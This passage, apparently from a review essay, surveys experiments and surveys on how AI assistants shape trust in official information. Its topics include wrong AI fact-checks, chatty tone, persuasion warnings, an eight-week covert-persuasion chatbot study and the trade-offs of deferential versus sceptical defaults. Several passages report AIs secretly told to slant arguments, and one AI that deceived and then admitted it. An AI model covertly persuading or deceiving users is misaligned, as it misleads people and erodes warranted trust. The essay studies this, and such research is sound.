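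People outside an experiment rarely get a correction like this one, which came within minutes, addressed everything the first AI had said, and followed an admission of deceit. The researchers didn't measure how long its effect on belief lasted or whether trust in the accused institutions recovered. Corrections may improve trust less than they improve the accuracy of beliefs, as happened with the rebuttals of election rumours.

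### Fact-checks that are wrong

An assistant does not need a hidden goal to damage trust in an accurate statement. It can simply make a mistake when someone asks whether the statement is true. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discuss each one with an AI fact-checker and rate it again. The fact-checkers used GPT-5.1 and searched either left-leaning or right-leaning news sites. The table gives the average change in trust in the first and second experiments:

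| | Fact-checker was right | Fact-checker was wrong | Fact-checker answered "Unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.96 and −1.02 | −0.63 and +0.19 |
| False headlines | −0.78 and −0.85 | +0.45 and +0.27 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

When the AI called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. The AI had less influence when it called a false headline true, perhaps because many false headlines already looked suspicious. The fact-checker's political slant made little difference.

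The AI's errors were not randomly assigned, so the headlines it got wrong may also have been harder for people to judge. But trust in true headlines moved in opposite directions depending on the AI's verdict, which would be hard to explain if people were ignoring the verdict.

Whether such a tool improves discernment depends on how often it is right. In these experiments, the fact-checkers correctly labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines. Suppose one is right 85% of the time about both kinds of headline and always gives a verdict. Using the changes from the first experiment, the gap in trust between true and false headlines would widen by:

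0.85 × (0.93 + 0.78) − 0.15 × (0.96 + 0.45) = 1.24 points

The gain would disappear at 45% accuracy, and below that the tool would make people's judgement worse. This assumes that people follow a bad fact-checker as readily as a good one, which is plausible only until they notice its mistakes.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), which tested an earlier model, ChatGPT 3.5, shows how a fact-checker can do harm. The model recognised 90% of false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data. Such a tool would look excellent in a test that used only false headlines. An assistant that treated official statements the same way would catch most of the wrong ones but also cast doubt on most that were right.

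Wrong advice from an AI can also make people less willing to admit uncertainty. In the three studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer a question. When an AI gave them wrong answers, they declined less often and felt more confident, but they were right only 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% without the AI. Small payments for accuracy did not significantly reduce the AI's influence. When officials and their critics still dispute the facts, "I don't know" may be the best answer, and a confident assistant could make people less willing to give it.

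### A friendly tone

*Chat but Verify*, a study by Liao and Sundar at Penn State University, found that people judged false health information more credible when an AI assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were testing a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information, in one case that ginger could work better than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers' explanation is that a chatty style makes people forget their usual view of machines as mechanical and incapable of human judgement.

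Every answer in that experiment was false, so it cannot show whether a chatty style also makes accurate answers more credible. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested both true and false answers in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right about half of them. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, and others a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The warm version roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It also nearly doubled the odds for a right one, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

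Warmth therefore seems to make people more willing to accept an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, it changes the response criterion (c) more than sensitivity (d′). A friendly assistant might thus win more acceptance for its answer whether it repeated a health agency's sound advice or contradicted it.

### Warnings about persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that AI models can sound confident, can have instructions to persuade, and may present only one side. Everyone then talked to an AI that was trying to change their view on a political issue. The short warning cut the AI's influence by 48%, or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which way the AI would argue gave no detectable extra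 protection.

The warning did not significantly reduce general trust in AI, which Orchinik and Rand take as a sign that it protects specifically against political persuasion. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people could trust AI in general as much as before and still discount everything it told them in that conversation, including the sound arguments. The experiments included no AI that was trying to inform people accurately, so they can't show whether the warning improved people's judgement or made them resist whatever the AI said.

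Suppose an assistant gives accurate information in nine out of ten conversations, each moving a user's beliefs 10 points towards the truth. In the tenth, it misleads the user and moves their beliefs 10 points away from the truth. On average, users move 8 points towards the truth per conversation. A warning that halved the influence of every conversation would cut this to 4 points. A warning would help only if it weakened misleading conversations much more than accurate ones, or if misleading conversations were more common.

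Warnings may reduce persuasion less when the AI's evidence is solid, since the warning in *Just the Facts* only slightly weakened the effect of the corrective conversation. But that warning was worded differently and the topics were factual, so the two results are not directly comparable.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of asking AI for information. Among 500 participants, the cards reduced trust in AI for health questions by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards written specifically about health reduced it further. Overall, the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident after seeing the cards than after the disclaimer, while those who enjoy thinking hard less than others do were less confident. The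 study did not test whether anyone got better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

### Tools for checking an answer

A tool for checking answers should improve discernment more than a warning does, because it can confirm true statements as well as refute false ones. Liao and Sundar tested a small icon warning that information might be wrong, a button that users had to click to check the answer, and an optional version of that button. The icon alone had no effect, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of users chose to check when it was optional.

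People who clicked voluntarily may already have been more suspicious. Because the assistant was always wrong, a button that made people doubt everything would have looked as successful as one that improved their judgement.

Yazan and colleagues' participants could check the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, with an ordinary web search. Checking was mostly a personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to visit these sites when the chatbot was wrong. The number of ordinary websites they visited did not predict whether they answered correctly, but consulting other AI tools did.

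The questions may have made web search look less useful than it is. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and took the wrong answers from common but misleading search results. Checking a figure on a statistics bureau's own website would be easier. But disputes about official information often resemble these questions, in that a critic's page appears next to the bureau's in search results.

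### Teaching people how misinformation persuades

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested a way to protect people against misinformation, using both true and false claims. They used an AI model to identify persuasion strategies, such as borrowing authority or stirring up fear, in 214,646 fact-checked claims. Some of their 749 American participants read about these strategies, practised spotting them in three claims, and read a reminder that a persuasive claim is not necessarily false. Everyone rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 false ones written by AI.

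Across all the claims, the training did not significantly improve discernment. It widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale for unfamiliar topics, but by only 0.04 points for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical in every group, so the training did not make people more skeptical in general.

When the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same material without the reminder, it became more suspicious of true claims and its discernment halved, whereas with the reminder its discernment more than doubled. People showed no such loss without the reminder, but it may still matter for them, because official statements often cite authority and warn of danger. A person who had learned to treat these as signs of deception could easily start doubting accurate statements.

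The training helped with unfamiliar information, and much official information is unfamiliar to the people who ask about it. However, Guo and colleagues' participants judged short claims by themselves. The training might be less effective against an AI that answers each of a user's doubts with another apparent fact.

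## Ordinary use, repeated use and trust in the assistant itself

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell the AI which side to argue. In ordinary use, nobody has told the assistant to defend or attack an institution such as the statistics bureau, and people may ask it about prices, vaccines and benefits for years. Its effect on their trust in public bodies then depends on how it discusses those bodies by default and how often they come up.

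### Default assistants and deliberative polls

The only instruction Hewitt and colleagues gave their six models for the policy conversations was not to reveal their name or maker. The conversations changed people's opinions, but an opinion about ranked-choice voting is not right or wrong in the way a belief about last year's inflation is. The researchers therefore used the deliberative poll as their standard for judging the change.

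In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then repeat the survey. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four polls that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in the United States between 2019 and 2023. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after deliberation with the average change after talking to an AI.

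The two sets of changes were positively associated for proposals about both US politics and AI chatbots. There was no sign of this association among people who had only chatted about travel. So by default, the models tended to move average opinion in the same direction as informed discussion had.

But on the US political questions, deliberation narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, while the AI conversations left it almost unchanged. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not quite significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given people the answers they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

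The same pattern could occur with trust. If an assistant mirrors its users' views, a person who rates the statistics bureau at 70 out of 100 might raise that rating to 75, while one who rates it at 30 might lower theirs to 25. The average would stay at 50, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect.

Agreement with a deliberative poll also doesn't show that an assistant is accurate. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose the briefing materials, and that an assistant with better information might rightly move people the other way. The method would still suit a study of trust. Citizens could question the bureau's statisticians and their critics, and researchers could check whether an assistant changed people's trust in the bureau in the same direction as the deliberation did.

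The lack of significant differences between the six models is only weak evidence that they have similar effects, because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. Users rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others, yet it changed opinions by a similar amount. Models do differ in persuasiveness when they are told to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

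### Looking up political facts

People who want political information may not want to discuss their opinions. For *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. In the previous four weeks, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs. When asked where they had found out about political issues, only 9% named chatbots, while 54% named television.

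The researchers then had 1,147 people research two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19), using either a chatbot or an internet search. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with true and false statements on all four topics. Doing the research increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones by about the same amount with either tool. Chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, and searchers took 20.

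This is weaker evidence of equality than the title suggests. Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13. That whole range would have to fall between −0.05 and 0.05 to show that the tools were equivalent, and it doesn't. Doing any research at all had an effect of 0.26, so the difference between the tools could plausibly be up to half that size.

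Some of the labels are also doubtful. The researchers counted "Today, 50% of UK energy is already provided by renewables" as true, although renewables supplied about half of the country's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. A participant who learned the correct figure would have looked misinformed.

The trial also measured trust, which few studies of ordinary chatbot use do. On each topic, participants rated statements such as "I TRUST politicians to tell the truth about immigration" and matching statements beginning "I DISTRUST". Other statements covered experts, the mainstream media, the internet and AI systems. Researching a topic did not clearly change trust, with no detectable difference between chatbot users and searchers.

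That is mildly reassuring, but the main analysis combined all five kinds of source. If the chatbot had raised trust in experts and lowered trust in politicians by the same amount, the combined score would not have changed. None of the statements were about an agency, a court or an election office. The chatbots date from 2024 and mostly could not search the web. Many search engines now put an AI summary above their results, so the two tools have become more alike.

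In a separate study of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to flatter users or to persuade them using only true information. Neither version changed beliefs or trust detectably more than the default. By contrast, other persuasion experiments found large effects. People looking up facts may ask narrower questions, which would leave the AI less room to argue.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

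A single conversation cannot show what an assistant does to someone who uses it every day. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service and studied 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks:

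| Group | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally | Irrelevant topic |
| One open conversation | Ordinary | Argued openly against the user's view of universal basic income |
| Control | Ordinary | Irrelevant topic |

Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money. They told the covert chatbot to raise it at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences.

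Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. On that measure, the open conversation shifted 21 in 100 people towards the side being argued, while the covert chatbot shifted 1 in 100, which was not statistically significant.

The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and topic suggestions to the service to create more chances for it to come up.

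The rarity of covert arguments does not fully explain their small effect. Among people who received at least one because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many covert arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The arguments were also short. Sentences naming basic income typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

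Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up. It may have been fading between exposures, because it was larger (0.099) among people who had raised a suitable subject within a day of the final survey. That comparison was not randomised, and the researchers made it only after seeing the data. Effects did fade in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), where 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican. Some of these conversations made people feel less hostile to the other party, but most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

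### What this implies for slow changes in trust

The eight-week study makes it seem less likely that a company could ruin a statistics bureau's reputation by slipping sceptical remarks into conversations about unrelated topics such as recipes and holidays. It is much less informative about users who bring up the bureau themselves, because they get a whole answer about it, which is closer to the open conversation than to a passing remark.

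An earlier test on the same service suggests this matters. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. The researchers had secretly told one version to argue that social media is good for mental health and the other to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect on basic income. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10, and after nine weeks it was close to zero.

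The belief that scientists consider social media harmful recovered more slowly. For about eight weeks, people who had talked to the slanted chatbot remained roughly 0.1 standard deviations less likely to agree with it. An assistant might therefore distort users' idea of what experts have concluded without changing their trust in experts. For example, a parent who trusts the health agency could reject its advice on a vaccine because they believe its scientists are divided.

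The study could also have missed a slow decline. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, or about 1.3 points on a 100-point trust scale with a standard deviation of 25. A loss of 1 point every eight weeks could easily go unnoticed at first but would add up to 6.5 points in a year. The flat weekly results give no reason to expect such a loss, but they cannot rule it out.

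Trust in an agency may also develop differently from an opinion about one policy. An assistant that explains how to renew a passport or claim a benefit describes a public body at work, whether or not the user thinks of this as politics. If the instructions are right, the user may think better of the office. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which 5.75% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Agencies therefore have more chances to come up than elections, but most conversations involve neither.

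The covert chatbot also argued against what each person already thought. An assistant that agrees with a suspicious user would meet less resistance, but nobody has tested whether eight weeks of agreement would deepen the suspicion. We also don't know whether the small effect on views on basic income lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled their second follow-up when the first found so little.

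### Do people trust chatbots more than officials?

People could come to rely less on public bodies because they prefer asking an assistant, even if it never criticises those bodies. The most quoted evidence comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that surveys people around the world about AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

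That wording suggests that people chose between the two. But according to the underlying figures in a Project Liberty newsletter, 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials to do so. These look like two separate ratings. If so, some of the 58% may trust their representative as much as their chatbot, or more.

The survey's wording also favours the chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the survey asked how far people trusted each party to act in their best interests. A chatbot serves one user at a time, while a representative has to weigh that user's interests against everyone else's. Someone could think a tax office is honest and competent and still not expect it to act in their personal interest.

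Other questions give different results. In the 2024 Ipsos survey that Luettgau and colleagues cite, people trusted AI about as little as they trusted politicians and advertising executives, who were among the least trusted groups. People may think of job losses and deepfakes when asked about "AI", but of a helpful tool when asked about "your AI chatbot". The Collective Intelligence Project itself finds that people trust chatbots more than the companies that make them.

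Each round of the survey included about 1,000 people from some 70 countries, or roughly 15 per country, which is too few to measure opinion in any one of them. The headline figure for trust in chatbots also varies. A post by the Collective Intelligence Project on a round with about 1,058 participants puts it at 50%.

Elected representatives are also a poor proxy for a statistics bureau. Civil servants are a more relevant comparison, and CleanTechnica (2026) reports that AI ranked above them in the index. But family doctors and public research institutions ranked above AI, so people had not turned away from official expertise in general.

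Surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project show little sign of a continuing rise in the share of people who agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The share rose slightly with each round between March and August 2025, and was about 38% in one of those rounds. In the later Round 9, which had 1,103 participants, it was 36.6%.

### Labels from an AI and from a ratings company

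*AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025) seems to test experimentally whether AI is displacing institutions. The researchers showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines each. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline's accuracy, others saw a media bias rating from Ground News, a company that compares news coverage, and a control group saw neither.

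The "institution" in the title is therefore a private company, and no public body took part. Only ChatGPT's label addressed the accuracy of the headline, so one would expect people's accuracy ratings to follow it more closely. Even so, the Ground News label raised the average accuracy rating slightly more than ChatGPT's did.

ChatGPT's advantage was that its labels influenced people of every political affiliation about equally, while the Ground News labels were less persuasive for conservatives. That could matter for an agency that one party distrusts. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same verdict on the same official figure and randomly attributing it to the bureau, an auditor or an AI assistant.

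### Trust in government and trust in domestic AI

If people were replacing trust in government with trust in AI, those who trust the government least might be expected to trust AI most. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, found the opposite in China. In early 2025 they surveyed 405 people who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products, and asked about trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, and ChatGPT. They measured trust in the assistants' competence and also emotional trust, such as a willingness to share feelings with them. The scores run from 1 to 5:

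| | Lower trust in government | Higher trust in government |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's competence | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| ChatGPT's competence | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Emotional trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| Emotional trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 |

"Lower" and "higher" mean one standard deviation below and above the average. People with more trust in the government trusted both assistants more, but the difference was greater for DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues argue that people extend their trust in the state to products it regulates.

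That is plausible, but the questions may explain part of the pattern. The government scale asked specifically about AI policy, for example whether the officials responsible for governing AI are trustworthy. People who like AI may well answer all of these questions favourably. The sample also leaned towards young students, and some respondents may not have felt free to criticise the government. A single survey cannot show whether trust in the government came first.

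### Substitution or general trustfulness

There are two main explanations for how trust in institutions and trust in assistants are related. Under substitution, people come to rely on the assistant in place of the institution, so one kind of trust falls as the other rises. Under general trustfulness, some people readily trust most things and others trust very little, so the two kinds of trust go together. The Chinese results favour general trustfulness, but both explanations can be true at once, as two imaginary users show:

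| | Trust in the assistant, January | Trust in the assistant, December | Trust in the bureau, January | Trust in the bureau, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting user | 80 | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Wary user | 30 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Over the year, both users lost 10 points of trust in the bureau and gained 10 points of trust in the assistant. Only a study that surveyed the same people again could find this. A pollster who surveyed them once would conclude that the two kinds of trust support each other, because in either month the user who trusts the assistant more also trusts the bureau more.

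Even then, the order of events matters. Someone who lost faith in the CDC after its leadership changed in 2025 might have started asking an AI assistant about vaccines as a result. Their trust in the assistant would have risen as their trust in the agency fell, but the assistant would not have caused the fall. Monthly surveys could show which change came first.

Researchers could get more convincing evidence from an experiment that randomly gives some people free access to a good assistant for a year and measures everyone's trust in several named agencies. If people substitute the assistant for the agencies, those with access should lose trust in the agencies, or at least visit their websites and call their helplines less often. Access should make no difference to trust in the agencies if general trustfulness is the only factor.

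People might visit the bureau less often and still rely on it as much. An assistant that puts inflation at 3% has probably taken the figure from the bureau, directly or through a news report. A user who trusts that answer still depends on the bureau's work, perhaps without knowing it. The bureau could then lose public support even though people need it as much as before.

### When users think the assistant is biased

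Trust in assistants may itself become partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested three bias warnings, the strongest of which weakened ChatGPT's economic corrections by 28%. One warning said that AI systems may be biased, without naming a side. Another said that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest added true information linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party, with a photograph of him beside one of its leading politicians.

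Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the strongest one. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

The strongest warning made people write longer messages and argue harder with the AI, rather than simply ignore it. Their general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, so a question about general trust would have understated how much more resistant they became.

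The researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful, so the warnings mostly made people less likely to be persuaded by arguments that economists would accept. An assistant that correctly defended an election count might likewise persuade fewer supporters of the losing party if their leaders had called the assistant biased. The same suspicion could protect those voters from an inaccurate assistant, but the experiment did not include one.

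Users can also become suspicious without a warning. In Velez and colleagues' study, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it, though it did not report trusting the chatbot less. A developer that slanted its assistant against a public body would therefore risk losing some users. But the differences were only about an eighth of a standard deviation, and few people would be able to tell which answers had been slanted.

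### Following the same users over time

No panel study appears to have tracked both people's use of AI assistants and their trust in a public institution. The panels that exist measure other things:

- In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves.
- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI about their well-being and reached 439 of them again about a year later.
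- *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) tracked trust in AI over three surveys, but the largest had only 36 respondents.

The growing closeness in the first of these studies makes the missing evidence more important, because studies of single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate the influence of one that people have used for years. Before their covert persuasion began, Velez and colleagues saw a similar trend, with average trust in their chatbot rising from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 within a month.

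A longer panel would also have to keep its participants. The Character.AI study lost 63% of its sample in a year. Velez and colleagues kept 81% of each group until the final survey by paying people every week. They were already asking weekly questions, so they could easily have added one about a health agency and one about a statistics bureau.

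## The risks of reflexive deference and reflexive scepticism

A developer could simplify an assistant's work by giving it a default for disputed official claims. The assistant could side with the responsible public body unless something is plainly wrong, or it could doubt official claims until an independent source confirms them. There are good arguments for both, and which does less harm depends on how often the institution is right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

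### Reasons to defer to officials

Agencies usually know more than the people who doubt them. A statistics bureau collects prices from thousands of shops and employs staff who have spent years learning to compare them. A user who thinks the bureau's 3% inflation figure is too low may have only a few receipts. The assistant hasn't collected any prices either, so it arguably has no better option than to repeat the bureau's figure, much as a family doctor accepts a laboratory result.

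An agency's expertise belongs to particular people and methods, and the agency can publish a statement that did not come from either. If a minister announces an inflation figure at a rally before the statisticians have finished their work, the statistics bureau's expertise is no reason to believe the figure. An assistant can often find out whether a figure came from the usual people using the usual method.

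Most official statements are accurate, and they concern things like filing deadlines and bus timetables. An assistant that accepted them all would seldom be wrong, but people usually ask about statements that are in dispute. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 statements, of which 950 are accurate, and users ask about 10% of the accurate ones and 80% of the inaccurate ones, because errors attract critics. The assistant is then asked about 95 accurate statements and 40 inaccurate ones, so the agency's accuracy on those statements is about 70%, compared with 95% overall. False rumours also lead users to ask about accurate statements, which would make the drop smaller. Either way, a developer needs to know how accurate the agency is on the statements people ask about.

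The third argument is that anyone can write "they rigged the count" in a few seconds, but disproving it can take weeks. The models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave too much weight to repeated claims, so an assistant that lost a little confidence in an institution with every new accusation would be easy to manipulate.

An accusation should count for little if people would probably make it whether or not it was true. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that officials rigged an election at 1%. If the losing side's supporters would allege fraud after 95% of honest elections and 99% of rigged ones, their allegations should raise the estimate only to about 1.04%.

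But officials can also easily deny fraud, whether or not it occurred. If they would do so after every honest election and 99% of rigged ones, their denial should lower the estimated probability of fraud only from 1% to 0.99%. A hand count watched by both parties is much more informative. If it would confirm 99% of honest results but only 5% of rigged ones, a confirmation should lower the estimate from 1% to about 0.05%. Because doubt and reassurance are both easy to offer, it makes sense to rely on evidence that would be hard to fake, whichever side provides it.

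### Reasons to doubt officials

Officials make honest mistakes, as the World Health Organization did about the airborne spread of COVID-19. They also have interests. A government wants good jobs figures before an election, and a police department wants people to think it responded quickly. A company or politician can capture an agency, which means bending it to serve their own ends instead of the public's.

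But critics also make mistakes and have interests. The private analyst who puts inflation at 7% may sell a newsletter to people who expect high inflation. Doubting the bureau is not a reason to believe the analyst, and an assistant that doubted both equally would leave the user with no estimate to rely on.

Accusations of capture are a poor guide on their own to whether an agency deserves trust, because opposing sides can make them against the same agency. In January 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main US association of children's doctors, published a childhood vaccine schedule to rival the CDC's. Axios' *Doctors offer rival childhood vaccine schedule to Trump administration's* (2026) quotes a health department spokesperson who said the AAP was angry because the CDC had "eliminated corporate influence" from its vaccine advice. Many scientists think Kennedy's politics have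 captured the agency instead. An assistant that distrusted every agency accused of capture would have distrusted the CDC both before and after Kennedy took over. It would do better to ask whether an agency's own specialists can still publish findings that its leaders dislike.

The argument most specific to AI is about scale. Suppose a million people each consult a different, independent source that is right 80% of the time. On every question, about 800,000 get the right answer, and the other 200,000 meet plenty of people who disagree with them. Now suppose they all ask one assistant that is also right 80% of the time. Average accuracy is the same, but on one question in five all million are wrong, and fewer people are left to notice the error.

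A sceptical assistant with a million users could make all of them doubt an honest election at once, so scepticism doesn't solve this problem. Wide use also has an advantage, because the developer can correct an error for everyone in an afternoon if somebody spots it. Users are more likely to spot it if the assistant shows its evidence.

Both defaults also remove an agency's reason to be honest, because they treat its honest and misleading statements alike. An agency would lose nothing by misleading people if assistants accepted whatever it published, and it would gain nothing by honestly releasing an embarrassing figure if they doubted everything it published.

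### How often the institution is right

The four patterns from the earlier example of 100 official statements show how much the choice depends on the institution. The table keeps each user's acceptance rates the same and changes only how many of the statements are accurate:

| | Correct judgements if 99% are accurate | If 80% are accurate | If 40% are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70 | 66 | 58 |
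| Deferential assistant | 89 | 76 | 48 |
| Sceptical assistant | 45 | 51 | 62 |
| Discriminating assistant | 85 | 83 | 79 |

The deferential assistant does better than the sceptical one when more than about 54% of the statements are accurate, which favours deference for most agencies in well-run countries. When 80% are accurate, the user of the sceptical assistant rejects about 59 statements, 44 of which are accurate.

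Deference even does better than the discriminating assistant when more than about 92% of the statements are accurate. The discriminating assistant's user still rejects 15% of accurate statements, and when almost none are inaccurate, those errors outweigh the benefit of catching the few that are. A better assistant would accept more statements from an institution with an excellent record, so it would need to know that record.

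That record can change, and an assistant with either default would not adjust. If an agency's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% after a change of leadership, the user of the deferential assistant would go from 76 correct judgements to 48, while the user of the discriminating assistant would make only four fewer. Few agencies are likely to be wrong 60% of the time overall, but a particular office might be on a particular subject, such as a police force describing a shooting in the first hours after it happens.

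### What each mistake costs

Counting correct judgements treats every mistake as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. Suppose a claim has a probability p of being true. Accepting it does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − p) × the cost of wrongly accepting. Rejecting it does harm only if it is true, so the expected cost of rejecting is p × the cost of wrongly rejecting. Accepting is the better choice when:

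p > cost of wrongly accepting ÷ (cost of wrongly accepting + cost of wrongly rejecting)

A water company might tell residents to boil their water. Obeying a mistaken notice wastes a little time, which we can count as a harm of 1, while ignoring a correct one could make a family ill, a harm of 50. A resident should therefore obey if the chance that the notice is right exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. When the company later announces that the water is safe, wrongly trusting it becomes the more harmful mistake, so the resident should rely on the announcement only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. If the company is right 90% of the time about both kinds of announcement, a careful resident should obey the notice but wait for a second test before drinking from the tap.

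The costs also change the ranking of the four patterns. This table gives the total cost of the user's mistakes over 100 statements, 80 of them accurate:

| | Both mistakes cost 1 | Wrongly accepting costs 5, wrongly rejecting costs 1 | Wrongly rejecting costs 5, wrongly accepting costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 34 | 74 | 130 |
| Deferential assistant | 24 | 88 | 56 |
| Sceptical assistant | 49 | 71 | 225 |
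| Discriminating assistant | 17 | 37 | 65 |

The deferential assistant leaves its user worst off when wrongly accepting a statement is the more serious mistake, even though that user makes 76 correct judgements. It does best of the four when wrongly rejecting a statement is more serious, although accepting all 100 statements would do better still, with a total penalty of 20.

An assistant should keep advice about what to do separate from claims about what is true. A resident can sensibly follow a boil-water warning that is probably mistaken. An honest answer would be "The water is probably fine, but boil it until the next test." An assistant that exaggerated the danger to make people careful would eventually damage the water company's credibility.

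The rule is also easy to abuse, because someone who treats one mistake as bad enough can make it recommend almost anything, such as telling parents to avoid a vaccine because of a harm nobody has found. Users also differ in what they stand to lose. It is therefore safer for an assistant to give the probability and describe the consequences of each mistake than to make a confident recommendation without disclosing how it weighed them.

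### Correcting falsehoods can increase doubt

A developer who teaches an assistant to fight misinformation might accidentally make it sceptical. The anti-misinformation interventions that Hoes and colleagues tested in 2024 lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones.

Even a small loss of belief in true claims matters when most of what people read is true. Suppose a warning lowers belief in false claims by 10 points and in true claims by 3. If 5 of every 100 claims are false, the warning removes a total of 50 points of misplaced belief and 285 points of justified belief. It does more good than harm only if more than 23% of the claims are false. In an experiment that shows people equal numbers of true and false claims, the same warning would appear to do more good than harm.

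Later work suggests that this side effect is avoidable. In 2026, Guo and colleagues taught people to recognise the strategies behind misinformation, and belief in true claims hardly changed. In the Kirk study, an AI that argued against conspiracy theories slightly raised trust in the official explanation. Both interventions dealt with specific strategies or claims, whereas a general warning to be careful gives people no way to tell which claims call for caution.

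### The CDC changes its page on autism

On 19 November 2025 the CDC reversed its public position on vaccines and autism. On the old page, the agency told readers that studies had shown no link, according to *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In the new version, *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency writes that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". KVIA reports that the agency made the change at Kennedy's direction.

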